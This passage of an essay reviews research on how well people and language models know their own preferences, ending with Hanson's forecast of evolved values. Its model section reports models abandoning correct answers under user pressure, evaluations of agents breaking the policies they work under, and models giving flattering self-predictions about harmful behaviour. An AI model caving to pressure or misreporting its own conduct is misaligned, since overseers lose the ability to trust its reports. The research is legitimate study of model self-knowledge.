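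In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13 per cent. Counting every sign of detection, including what people said in interviews afterwards, the figure was at most 26 per cent. People were no more likely to notice a swap when the two faces were less alike.

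Most people explained a choice they hadn't made. Some mentioned features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as her smile, when the woman in the photograph they were holding looked solemn. Independent raters found the explanations for swapped faces as confident, detailed and emotional as those for faces people had actually chosen.

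Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness. It shows that confidence and detail are not evidence that an explanation is grounded. But people may still be able to tell which of two faces they prefer while both are in front of them. The participants had just pointed to one, and may have forgotten a choice between two strangers because it didn't matter to them.

People also make mistakes when they predict their feelings. In *Immune neglect* (1998), students who had never been through a break-up predicted that their general happiness two months after one would be, on average, 3.89 on a seven-point scale. Students whose relationships had ended within the past two months reported 5.42, about the same as the 5.27 reported by those who had never had a break-up. Single students were about right when they predicted how happy they would be six months into a relationship. The paper's proposed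 explanation is that people don't foresee how well they will console themselves.

The two groups of students may have differed in other ways. Some of those who had been through a break-up had presumably wanted it. Researchers also dispute the size of the error. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, attribute much of it to the way researchers ask the question. Someone asked to predict how she will feel in general after an election may instead predict how she will feel about the election. The break-up study asked about general happiness, so this criticism applies to it. *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) replies that Levine and her colleagues left out contrary studies and misclassified others. According to *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors*, people overestimate their future feelings in some studies, underestimate them in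 others and are sometimes accurate. Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, note that several studies have concerned specific, often rare events, such as elections.

Even large errors in predicting feelings don't show that people are ignorant of their preferences. A student may stay in a bad relationship because she overestimates how miserable a break-up would make her. If she says she prefers to stay, she is still right about what she will choose.

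### Asking better questions

Early studies that compared stated and actual weights were discouraging. Newell and Shanks cite one from 1972 in which 13 professional stockbrokers evaluated shares, and the weights they reported had a correlation of only 0.34 with the weights their judgements implied. But they argue that such studies may underestimate what people know. A fair test, in their view, has to meet four criteria:

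- Reliability: answers should not depend on irrelevant pressures, such as the wish to please the experimenter.
- Relevance: the question should concern the information that the person actually used.
- Immediacy: the question should come during the choice or as soon as possible afterwards.
- Sensitivity: the person should get the same cues when reporting as when choosing.

When researchers ask a stockbroker how important a company's earnings are, he may describe how well earnings predict share prices, not how much he relied on them. Researchers infer the weight he actually gave each factor from a long series of judgements, but he gets only one attempt, at the end, to state those weights himself.

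People are often better at recognising their weights than at stating them. In a study that Newell and Shanks describe, doctors decided whether to prescribe drugs for 130 imaginary patients. Ten months later, each doctor saw 12 bar charts, one of which showed the weights implied by their own decisions, and picked the three that looked most familiar. The doctors included their own chart 48 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. They evidently knew something about how they made decisions, even if they might have had trouble putting it into numbers.

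Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found that people had much better access to their own preferences. Participants made 100 choices between two options that differed on nine features. In two studies the options were imaginary homes to rent. In a third they were real films, and participants later had to watch the trailer for one of them. Afterwards, participants reported how much weight they had given each feature. The average correlation between reported and actual weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two home studies and 0.57 in the film study.

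Unlike older studies, this method did not assume that everyone weighs all the features and adds them up. Only 40 per cent of participants did so, while others used shortcuts, such as counting the features on which one home was better. In the studies of homes, about half the participants relied on a single feature. A rule like "always take the bigger home" is easy to report, which raised the average correlations, but without these participants they were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Participants were worse at saying which combination of shortcuts they had used. Between 35 and 47 per cent got it completely right, compared with 17 per cent by chance.

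To test whether the reports were grounded, the researchers showed each participant's choices to another person and paid that person to work out the weights. The observers' average correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, which were 0.17 and 0.25 lower than the participants' own. So much of the participants' accuracy, but not all of it, could have come from watching their own choices. Participants with more experience of such choices were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they were demographically similar to the person they were watching. This suggests that the remaining accuracy didn't come from some other private source of information, such as memories of choosing homes in the past.

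These results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes, and the average prediction was 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted more. Participants' accuracy ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance, and questionnaires about how insightful people consider themselves did not predict who would do well. An investigator therefore shouldn't trust a person's self-reports just because that person seems reflective.

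The task probably made introspection easier than it usually is. Participants saw the features listed in a table, had to wait seven seconds before each choice, and knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they were choosing. Farber (2026) reports much worse results in a student thesis about food. Of 471 people who made 27 choices between foods that differed in nine features, only 12.9 per cent correctly named the feature that mattered most in their choices, compared with the 11 per cent expected from random guessing. However, 27 choices may be too few to identify the most important of nine features. Morris and colleagues used 100 because their simulations showed that measuring one person's weights accurately requires many choices.

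Comparing people with observers also can't establish what caused a report. Shanks and Newell concede in *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*, a reply to their critics, that people may construct what they report after the decision, and that it is hard to show such knowledge caused the choice. A stronger test would be to change someone's weights in a way she couldn't predict and see whether her report changed too. Morris and colleagues suggest doing this with subtle visual cues known to affect choices. Researchers can do it more directly with language models, by training a model to weigh features in a particular way and then asking it for the weights.

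### When there may be nothing to know

If a person's report doesn't match her choices, she may be ignorant of her preference, or she may not have had one until somebody asked. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found evidence for the second possibility in 1971. One of their bets gave a 99 per cent chance of winning 4 dollars and a 1 per cent chance of losing 1. Another gave a 33 per cent chance of winning 16 dollars and a 67 per cent chance of losing 2. Both are worth about 3.95 dollars on average. Many people given choices like this took the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one.

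If each person had one stored ranking, both questions should have revealed it. Slovic and Lichtenstein concluded that people often construct a preference when asked for one, using a method that depends on the question. Someone naming a price may start from the 16 dollars and adjust down too little, while someone choosing may pay more attention to the chance of losing.

The psychologist Nick Chater goes further in *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), arguing that we improvise our beliefs and desires from moment to moment, guided by memories of earlier improvisations, and have no hidden store of them to consult. On this view, looking inward for a preference you have never expressed is like searching a novel for a character's shoe size when the author never mentioned it.

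We can test whether a person has a settled preference, and whether she knows it, by asking her to make the same choice on different days, in different words and alongside different options. If her choices are stable but her reports don't match them, she has a preference and doesn't know it. If her choices change with the wording, she may have no settled preference to know. By this test, most participants in Morris and colleagues' studies had settled preferences, because their weights were steady enough to fit 100 choices. They may have settled on those weights during the ten practice choices, but a person can know a preference constructed this way if it lasts.

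Part of a preference may be constructed while the rest is stable. In 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students whether they would buy various goods at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security numbers, and then how much they would pay. Students with high digits offered more, but nearly all the students offered more for the better of two wines. They seem to have had a ranking of the wines but no fixed price for either.

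*Three anchorings* uses a similar example to ask which influences on a price reveal a preference. Almost everyone agrees that people show a bias when random digits affect how much they pay, and a preference when they pay more for delicious chocolates than for disgusting ones. Opinions differ about people who pay less when the seller is rude. Choices alone don't settle this, since in all three cases changing one detail changes the price. An investigator therefore has to decide which influences reveal preferences before saying whether a self-report is wrong.

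When people are asked about a whole way of life, it is even harder to tell whether they don't know their preference or don't have one. The philosopher William James went for a day to Chautauqua, an ideal community with lectures, sports and no crime. He was so charmed that he stayed for a week, and was astonished at his relief when he left. In *Utopia*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, Hanson and the philosopher Agnes Callard disagree about what such cases show. Hanson suggests that our real motives differ from those we think we have, and that we notice this only on the rare occasions when we get what we said we wanted. Callard replies that there may be no settled fact about what we want, because we are incoherent and haven't yet worked our way towards wanting anything in particular.

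She also argues that we couldn't solve the problem by identifying and satisfying the hidden motive. If James missed struggle, the planners could add some, but he would probably find it fake. Hanson answers that people may want their efforts to actually produce the result, and may also want to keep some motives hidden. This could be true, but it makes his account harder to test, because a wish to keep motives hidden can explain why someone rejects any world designed to satisfy them.

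L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that someone deciding whether to have a first child can't know what it will be like for her, because she can learn that only by having one. The experience may also change what she cares about. She therefore can't decide in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and judging how much she would value it.

People make such decisions, so they evidently have present preferences about them, which may rest on what other parents say or on curiosity about a new kind of life. But they can't introspect on the preferences they will have afterwards, because those don't exist yet. *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* criticises Paul's view of what people can imagine, using a meta-analysis that tests whether people forecast their feelings about transformative experiences less accurately than their feelings about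 other events. Equally accurate forecasts would count against Paul's claim that imagination fails in these cases, but they wouldn't help someone decide whether to go by their present values or the ones they will have later.

### Whether ignorance is useful

If people have preferences they don't know about, it may be because knowing them would be a disadvantage. The biologist Robert Trivers suggested in 1976 that if animals benefit from deceiving each other, selection will favour those that detect deception. It should then also favour some self-deception, because someone who doesn't know she is lying won't give herself away by seeming nervous. This benefit depends on lies showing in a face or voice, so agents built differently may not share it.

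Kevin Simler and Hanson apply this idea to everyday life in *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018). They argue that people hide selfish motives, such as a desire for status, from themselves so they can hide them better from others. Much of their evidence is behaviour that doesn't fit the motives people give. For example, in an American experiment in the 1970s, some families got free medical care and others had to pay part of the cost. Those with free care used considerably more of it but ended up little healthier on average. Simler and Hanson infer that people seek medical care partly to show that they care about each other.

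But a woman who seeks useless treatment for her husband may sincerely want him to be healthy and overestimate what medicine can do. We could test this by correcting her belief, as with Anna's belief about rents. If she understood that the extra treatment wouldn't help and still wanted it, concern for his health would be a poor explanation of her choice. The experiment with free care didn't test this.

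An experiment published by Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele in 2019 provides more direct evidence that deceiving oneself can help to persuade others. People took an intelligence test, and some then learned that they could earn money by convincing others they had done well. These people became more confident that they had done well, and greater confidence made people more convincing. This supports Trivers's mechanism for beliefs about ability, but it doesn't show that people lose track of their own preferences for the same reason.

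Critics of Trivers point out that people are poor at detecting lies. In laboratory studies they are right about 54 per cent of the time, when guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, so a liar may have little need to deceive herself. William von Hippel and Trivers replied in 2011 that most of these studies involve strangers with little at stake and no chance to ask questions, whereas our ancestors lied to people who knew them well. Someone who deceives herself about what she wants may also plan badly for it.

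Some ignorance probably has no function. Self-deception should produce flattering errors, especially about things that affect a person's reputation, but there is nothing flattering about failing to notice a preference for stockings on the right. Even errors that look self-serving may have another cause. People are less likely to help someone in distress when others are present, and those who fail to help deny that the others influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson report that people who only heard the experiments described also predicted that the presence of others would make no difference, either to themselves or to anyone else. A mistaken theory about human behaviour explains both sets of answers, so the denials need not be attempts to protect self-image.

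### Wants that people disown

Suppose a man says he wants to finish his novel but spends every evening playing video games. His friends could either help him write or accept that he would rather play. Hanson has argued that siding with the conscious part of the mind is biased, and that a fair solution would be a compromise between conscious and unconscious interests.

His opponents reply that many unconscious urges aren't preferences, because they don't steer a person towards anything once the situation changes. The man may find it hard to stop playing when the console is in front of him, but feel no loss if a friend borrows it for a month. He would take a pill that removed the urge to play, but not one that removed his wish to write, because then the novel would never exist.

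Lending out the console is a useful way to test whether the man's urge to play is a habit or a preference. If he forgets about games once it is gone, his urge resembles the habit of a rat that presses a lever for sugar it no longer wants. If he buys another console and hides it from his wife, he is pursuing games across different situations, as addicts do when they find new ways to get a drug. His wish to play is then a preference, whether or not he admits it, because it determines how he ranks his options and what he chooses.

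The pill is less informative, because we learn from the man's answer only what he would say when asked. The desire he disowns may affect whether he actually takes the pill. Some people who complain about procrastinating avoid a method that might cure it because they fear it would work. Keeping the pill in a drawer for a year would be evidence that he would rather keep playing.

Showing that he has both preferences doesn't settle which one his friends should support. Someone who cares about his enjoyment might favor the games, if he enjoys them, while someone who cares about the life he would choose on reflection might favor the novel. His friends shouldn't predict his evenings only from what he says he wants, but he may still sincerely want to write even if he spends those evenings on games. If he turns down a promotion to keep his mornings free for writing, his wish to write affects his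 choices too.

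## Testing how well language models know their own preferences

If we ask a language model whether it would rather write a poem or tidy a spreadsheet, it will usually pick one and give a sensible reason. But its training text includes many descriptions of people's tastes and of AI assistants, so it could answer this way without drawing on whatever drives its choices. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, notes that a model may correctly describe itself as a transformer, the standard design for language models, only because its developers trained it to.

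Developers also influence how models talk about their inner lives. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) points out that if training rewards a model for denying that it has feelings, its denials are not evidence that it has none. Claims of suffering from a model trained to make them would not be evidence of suffering either.

Comparing a model's descriptions of its preferences with its choices helps test whether it knows them, but common sense can make the two agree. Most people like large flats, and a model may rely on that fact both when it chooses a flat and when it describes its taste in flats. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) suggest in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* that this is why all but the smallest of the models they tested described their choices better than chance before any special training. A good test therefore needs to measure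 the model's choices and use preferences that the model could not have guessed.

### Taking the self out of the question

The test also needs a control, because a model's report can correlate strongly with its own weights without showing self-knowledge. Suppose a model, like the woman choosing between flats in the earlier example, makes choices that fit weights of 5, 3 and 1 but reports weights of 4, 4 and 1. The correlation is 0.87. But if a second model's choices fit weights of 4, 4 and 1, the first model's report correlates perfectly with those weights, so it describes the second model better than the first. If the first model also answers 4, 4 and 1 when we ask how AI systems in general choose flats, we learn nothing extra by asking it about itself.

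The control can miss real self-knowledge when models have similar preferences. If two models both had weights of 5, 3 and 1 and the first reported exactly those weights, its report would fit both equally well, even if it came from self-knowledge. Failing to beat the control is therefore most informative when the models' preferences differ.

### Preferences learned from choices alone

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave models preferences that nobody could guess. They invented 100 characters, such as a Macbeth shopping for a flat, and assigned each one five random weights, between −100 and 100, for features such as ceiling height. Macbeth was therefore as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They then trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character. The training examples showed which option the character chose but not the weights.

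The researchers had the trained models make new choices and estimated the weights behind them. These correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had learned the preferences fairly well. The researchers also asked the models how heavily they weighed each feature, in separate conversations where the models couldn't look back at their choices. The reported weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The original models' answers to the same questions correlated with the trained models' estimated weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense doesn't explain how well the trained models reported their weights.

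Training made the models' reports more accurate. After the researchers trained the models on the correct weights for half of the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. By comparison, people choosing homes in one of Morris and colleagues' studies averaged 0.80. Reports also improved for new characters whose preferences the researchers had never set, with correlations rising from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. This last result is harder to interpret because a model can use common sense both to choose for a new character and to report its preferences, and some of the improvement may come from learning how to use the scale.

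Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Training on choices may have separately taught the models how to choose and what to say about their choices. The reports would then match the models' preferences without being based on them. The preferences also belonged to characters the models were playing, such as Macbeth choosing a flat. A model that can describe a character's preferences may still be unable to describe those of its usual assistant persona.

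### Where a preference has to be stored

To find out whether such reports are grounded, Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment on openly available models from the Qwen3 family. They kept each original network unchanged and trained only an adapter, a small set of extra parameters spread through its layers. They also saved copies of the largest model during training. In an early copy, the weights behind the model's choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. In a later copy, the two figures were 0.92 and 0.83, even though no training example had included a request for a report.

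So the model learned to choose well long before it could describe how it chose. By the end of training, smaller models chose about as well as the largest one, but their reports of how they chose stayed poor. Two of them reported weights that tended to run opposite to their actual ones. The researchers can't fully explain this.

To find what had changed between the two copies, they removed the adapter's 64 layers one after another. The later copy's choices changed five or six layers sooner than the earlier copy's. They suggest that the model already has machinery for putting things into words, which can use a preference only if the network stores it early enough.

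The researchers tested this idea on a 40-layer model, which reported its preference poorly when they trained every layer. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers made its reports much more accurate. Training only later layers left the reports no more accurate than chance, or worse, so the benefit didn't come simply from training fewer weights. This experiment is better evidence than the comparison of the two copies, because the researchers controlled where the network could store the preference.

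Next, the researchers tested whether they could tell if a model's reports were accurate without reading them. They made 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair learned the same new character from the same data, but one started from the early copy and the other from the later copy. All 64 models chose well, but only the 32 that started from the later copy reported accurately. For each model, the researchers estimated how much each part of the newly trained adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting, then calculated how similar the two sets of contributions were.

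Suppose an adapter had three parts, which contributed 3, 4 and 0 to choosing and 4, 3 and 0 to reporting. Multiplying the matching contributions and adding the results gives 24. Each set of contributions has a length of 5 (the square root of the sum of its squares), so the similarity is 24 / (5 × 5), or 0.96. If only the third part contributed to reporting, the similarity would be 0.

The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. In the accurate reporters, layer 38 mattered most for both tasks. In the others, layer 38 mattered most for reporting, but layer 49 mattered most for choosing, presumably too late for layer 38 to use. When the researchers switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other, the accurate reporters needed only an eighth to a twelfth as many parts as the others to recover a given share of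 the adapter's effect.

This is the most direct evidence so far that a model's report about a preference can be grounded, but it has gaps. The scores vary so much within each group that they can't establish whether a single model's reports are grounded. A high score is a good sign that they are, but a low score is weak evidence either way. Every model that reported accurately also started from the later copy, so longer training might explain part of the difference. Within the early copy alone, reports were slightly more accurate for characters with higher similarity scores, but the correlation was only 0.20 and barely distinguishable from zero. In Google's Gemma 4, only some training runs of the larger of two models produced accurate reports, though the one accurate adapter the researchers examined also stored preferences early.

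When Atkinson and colleagues let their largest Qwen3 model reason before answering, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training. It may have worked through some hypothetical choices and inferred the weights from them, much as an observer would.

### Asking models about their own behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models about their existing behaviour rather than behaviour installed for the experiment. They used nine evaluations and twelve model entries. Six entries were small or medium-sized models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning.

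In one evaluation, a model answered exam questions correctly and the user insisted that the answers were wrong. The researchers measured how often the model gave in and abandoned its answer in each school subject, then asked it to predict those rates. The score was the correlation between the predicted and measured rates, so a high score required predicting higher rates for the subjects in which the model gave in more often. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never give in, which counted as a correlation of zero.

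| What the prediction rests on | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's report about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its prediction after seeing its record in other situations | 0.19 |
| Its prediction after seeing the exact test items | 0.24 |
| Its prediction about capable AI agents in general, after seeing the same items | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, after seeing the same items | 0.35 |
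| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Information about the test helped, but asking the model about itself did not. Asking about AI agents in general worked at least as well, and the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could be due to chance. After models saw the items, their answers fitted their own behaviour at 0.27 and other models' behaviour at 0.25. Similarly, the report of 4, 4 and 1 fitted another model at least as well as the model that gave it.

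The descriptions addressed the model as "you" even when the final question was about AI agents in general, so the model might have imagined itself in the situation and answered about itself. When Blandfort and Pawar rewrote the descriptions without "you", answers about the model and about AI agents in general were again equally accurate.

Another objection is that the models may have had little to know about themselves in particular. To estimate how much of a model's behaviour was specific to it, the researchers divided the correlation between its behaviour and other models' average behaviour by the highest correlation that measurement noise allows, squared the result and subtracted that from 1. If the two correlations were 0.45 and 0.9, the share specific to the model would be 1 − 0.5², or 75 per cent. The share was only about 4 per cent for accuracy on exam questions, because models find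 the same subjects hard. It was highest in evaluations of whether agents break the policies they work under, where it reached about 97 per cent.

In the two evaluations of that kind, models' predictions about themselves scored 0.11 and 0.22, higher than their predictions about AI agents in general, which scored −0.09 and 0.02. But other models' predictions about themselves scored 0.24 and 0.21, so even these results don't clearly show self-knowledge. The models saw only how each task began, and they may have failed because a long interaction is hard to foresee. Across all nine evaluations, self-predictions made with the items in view added a little to what other models' behaviour already predicted. The models may have a little self-knowledge, or they may only have noticed something in the items.

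Models predicted more favorable rates for themselves than for AI agents in general. Where a high rate was harmful, their predictions for themselves were about 15 percentage points lower. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is creditable, they were higher. The wording of the answers suggests one reason. When asked "would you", models tended to declare a policy, such as "I would not", and give a rate of exactly zero, whereas the same models estimated a frequency when asked about AI agents in general. Declaring a policy, like a smoker saying "I won't have one tonight", expresses an intention and is less reliable as a prediction than a forecast.

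The larger models did no better at knowing themselves, although the results are too uncertain to rule out a small improvement. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of how readily each said yes to different kinds of question. All four became much better at predicting this tendency, but the improvement didn't spread broadly to other behaviour. The training also changed the tendency, so a model's predictions could partly describe how it behaved before training.

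They also trained models to predict a detail of their own next reply, such as its second word. This training raised Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 45.8 to 73.6 per cent but barely improved its reports about its general behaviour, where the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.19. The researchers suggest that the network computes the details of a reply while producing it, so training only has to connect that information to an answer. How often the model does something across many situations may not be represented anywhere in the network while it handles a single one.

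### Stated tastes and costly choices

Most of those evaluations concern misconduct or skill. Tagliabue and Dung tested something closer to taste in three Claude models. They first asked each model hundreds of times what it would like to talk about. Then they built a virtual space with four rooms of letters for the model to read and answer. One room held letters on the model's favourite topics, and the other three held coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. A model with no preference would read about 25 per cent of its letters in the first room.

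In some sessions, after the model had read four letters, entering the favourite room cost 20 coins and entering the room of criticism cost 2. In others, the model instead earned 2 coins for entering the favourite room and 20 for entering the room of criticism.

| Share of letters read that were on favourite topics | No coins | Favourite room costs most | Favourite room pays least |
|---|---|---|---|
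| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |

The third model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, read only 26 per cent of its letters in its favourite room even when no coins were involved, so its stated interests barely predicted its choices. Opus 4's stated tastes did predict its choices, and coins weakened that link less than they did for Sonnet 4. Tagliabue and Dung argue that 25 per cent is still a lot for an option that costs ten times as much or pays a tenth as much. This assumes that the models cared about coins, but nobody had told them what the coins were for. The models also gained or spent coins by entering a room, not by reading letters, and some walked in and out to collect coins without reading anything.

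The study did not test whether a model's own statements predict its choices better than another model's statements would, and its data suggest that this comparison would matter. When asked what they would most like to discuss, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 both kept returning to consciousness and understanding, so either model's statements would probably have predicted the other's choice of room.

Self-reports that couldn't be checked against choices were less stable. Tagliabue and Dung adapted a wellbeing questionnaire scored from 42 to 294. Asking Opus 4 to answer in a code block raised its average score from 178 to 204. Telling Sonnet 4 to assume it disliked cats raised its score from 170 to 198. The answers were consistent within any one wording, so a researcher who used only one might have mistaken the result for a settled view.

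### Planting a concept and asking about it

These studies leave it uncertain what the model was thinking when it answered, so some researchers put a known concept into a model's activations and ask whether it notices anything. Lindsey found a direction for a word such as "poetry", much as Berg and Kaiser did for valence. He told the model that he might plant a thought, then steered it along that direction during the conversation. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept on about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials with nothing planted, it never claimed to notice anything.

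A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the planted thought before mentioning the word, so it couldn't have inferred the answer from its own output. Planting concepts also didn't make it say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no. But Opus 4.1 often also described how the thought felt, and the experiment doesn't show whether those details were true. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had recognised the concept.

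In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that a model can detect a planted concept without being able to name it. They planted 821 concepts in two large open models. At the best layers, Qwen3 detected 53.9 per cent and Llama 3.1 detected 31.7 per cent, but neither correctly named more than about 14 per cent at any layer. When Qwen3 named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" about three-quarters of the time. It seems to have detected that something was odd and then guessed what it was, much as Nisbett and Wilson's subjects filled in a plausible reason.

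Qwen3 raised no false alarms in 30 trials, and Llama raised none in 50. These samples are small. A model that raised false alarms 10 per cent of the time would still have about a 4 per cent chance of raising none in 30 trials. In a harder control, the researchers planted a concept and asked whether *another* model had a planted thought. At many layers, the models said yes as often as they did when asked about themselves. Even at one of the better settings, Qwen3 said 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It reported planted thoughts more often than that, so the researchers conclude that some of the detection is real.

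In smaller models, a general shift towards saying yes may fully explain the apparent detection, as *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports it did in Llama-3.1-8B.

A model's denial isn't reliable either. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) planted concepts in an earlier part of a conversation, then removed them before asking the model whether it had detected one. The probability that their 32-billion-parameter Qwen model would answer yes was 0.3 per cent. This rose to 39.9 per cent after the model read a document explaining how such a concept could leave traces, while the probability of a false alarm rose only from 0.2 to 0.8 per cent. But the same document made a larger Llama model less accurate, and when the question was vaguer, Qwen did best after reading meaningless filler. The planted concept was the same in all these cases, so the prompt must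 have affected whether the model reported it.

The effect of training supports the same conclusion. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) finds that a version of Gemma 3 trained only to predict text reported noticing something in about 40 per cent of trials, whether or not the researchers had planted anything. Another model, OLMo, became able to tell the difference when developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. When the researchers suppressed the activity behind Gemma's learned tendency to refuse requests, its detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and its false alarms rose from zero to 7.3 per cent. So training can enable a model to report an internal state and can also lead it to deny having one.

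### How far the results conflict

The positive and negative results are mostly about different things. In the experiments with invented characters, a preference consisted of five weights, the question listed the five features, and training consisted of little besides those choices. Blandfort and Pawar asked how often a model would misbehave or make mistakes across many kinds of situation. A person may know that she values honesty, or exactly what she likes in a flat, and still be bad at predicting how often she would pad an expense claim or how well she would do in an exam.

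Atkinson and colleagues' smaller models chose well but reported their preferences badly, even in a task designed to make reporting easy, which also makes the failures in ordinary models less surprising. If accurate reporting depends on where training happens to store a preference, we should expect it to fail often in ordinary models, whose developers didn't choose where to store preferences with reporting in mind. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models lack self-knowledge partly because ordinary training doesn't reward it. That can't be the whole explanation, since training didn't reward it in Atkinson and colleagues' models either, and one of them acquired it anyway.

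Researchers disagree about how well models know the preferences they have before anyone trains new ones into them. Plunkett and colleagues found correlations of 0.46 and 0.40 between reported and actual preferences of this kind, even before the models had practised reporting. They didn't check whether another model's report, or a report about what people in general would want, would have matched as closely. Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest it might have. To find out, researchers could take two models that reliably prefer different tasks, ask each what it prefers, and see whether each report fits the model that gave it better than the other model.

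The planted-concept experiments show that an internal state can cause a model to report that state, so not all of its self-reports are generic descriptions. But these experiments planted concepts, such as bread, rather than preferences. A closer test would use the direction in Gemma's activations that Gilg and colleagues found to control its choice between tasks. Researchers could shift the model's activations for a task either way along that direction, then ask the model how strongly it wants to do the task and whether its view has just changed. Asking only which task it prefers would not be enough, because naming a task in answer to that question is hardly different from choosing it.

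## Forecasting preferences when agents compete to reproduce

We can't offer choices to creatures that don't exist yet or ask them what they want, so a forecast of their preferences has to start from the process that will produce them. If that process is competition to reproduce, we can learn from how it shaped dogs, worms and people. Hanson makes a bold forecast of this kind, that our distant descendants will know quite abstractly that they value having more descendants.

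### Hanson's argument

The argument in *On Evolved Values* has four premises:

- Selection continues. Our descendants, whether biological or artificial, will go on differing in ways that they pass on and that affect how many descendants they leave.
- Selection depends on results. After enough of it, a creature acts roughly as if it had accurate beliefs and valued descendants, at least in the kinds of environment its ancestors lived in.
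- Abstract thought improves. People can already reason abstractly about their values, but they mostly act on a tangle of habits and desires that they understand poorly.
- When environments vary, a simple aim guides action better than a tangle does. A creature that wants descendants can work out what to do in a situation that none of its ancestors met.

The conclusion is that the creature ranks options by how many descendants they will bring, stores this aim explicitly instead of spreading it over many tastes, and knows that this is what it wants. The premises don't support these three claims equally. The first two premises concern only behaviour, and a creature with well-chosen tastes could behave in the same way, so the case for an explicit aim depends on the other two premises. The claim about self-knowledge also requires assuming that a creature can report whatever aim it reasons from.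 We can't take this for granted, because some of the language models that Atkinson and colleagues trained chose well but described their choices badly.

Hanson had suggested more detail about the form in April 1997, drawing on two papers by economists. Lawrence Blume and David Easley found that competition among investors favours maximal patience, accurate beliefs and a utility equal to the logarithm of wealth. Selection favours the same utility for shared risks. Ingemar Hansson and Charles Stuart found that sexual reproduction in a stable population should, on average, make creatures discount the future by a factor of 2 per generation, because a child carries only half of each parent's genes. With generations of 25 years, that is about 2.8 per cent a year. A creature that copies itself whole has no such reason to discount. Hanson therefore expected a future of very patient, risk-averse creatures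 that reproduce without sex.

Hanson doesn't think the conclusion depends much on how those creatures organise themselves. If mobs punish anyone who breaks their norms, or a world government decides who may reproduce, selection will favour creatures that please the mob or the government. He expects them to seek that approval as a means to having descendants.

### What a small advantage does over a long time

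Suppose one lineage grows by 1 per cent per period and another by 0.9 per cent. After 100 periods, the ratio of the faster lineage's size to the slower one's has risen by only about 10 per cent. After 10,000 periods, it has risen by a factor of (1.01/1.009)^10,000, or about 20,000. If the faster lineage started as one member in a million, it needs about 14,000 periods to match the slower one in size and about 4,600 more to make up 99 per cent of the population.

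If a period is a human generation of 25 years, the rare lineage takes about 350,000 years to catch up. But Bostrom (2004) points out in *The Future of Human Evolution* that uploads, minds copied from brains onto computers, could double their numbers in days. If a period were one day, the rare lineage would catch up in 38 years.

Growth of 1 per cent per period would multiply a population by about 10^43 over 10,000 periods, so both lineages must run out of room long before then. Bostrom notes that even a civilisation spreading in all directions at the speed of light would gain resources far more slowly than an unchecked population grows. The ratio of 20,000 therefore holds only if the faster lineage keeps the same relative advantage after room runs out, and if the advantage never switches to the other lineage. If it switched in half of all periods, neither lineage would gain on the other overall.

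Descendants must also keep their lineage's way of life. An advantage of 0.1 per cent would disappear if one in a thousand of the faster lineage's members switched to the slower lineage's way of life each period and nobody switched back. A new lineage can also die out by chance. In a population of constant size, a single founder with a 0.1 per cent advantage has about one chance in 500 of starting a lineage that lasts, so such founders would probably have to appear hundreds of times before one succeeded.

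### Whether foresight replaces taste

Hanson's forecast raises the question of why creatures today want food and sex instead of descendants. The usual answer is that a creature has too few offspring to learn from them which acts produce descendants. In a second message that month, *Re: Evolved Preferences* (1997), Hanson wrote that long-term domination of the population had so far been too abstract a value for genes to encode, so creatures evolved more direct values instead.

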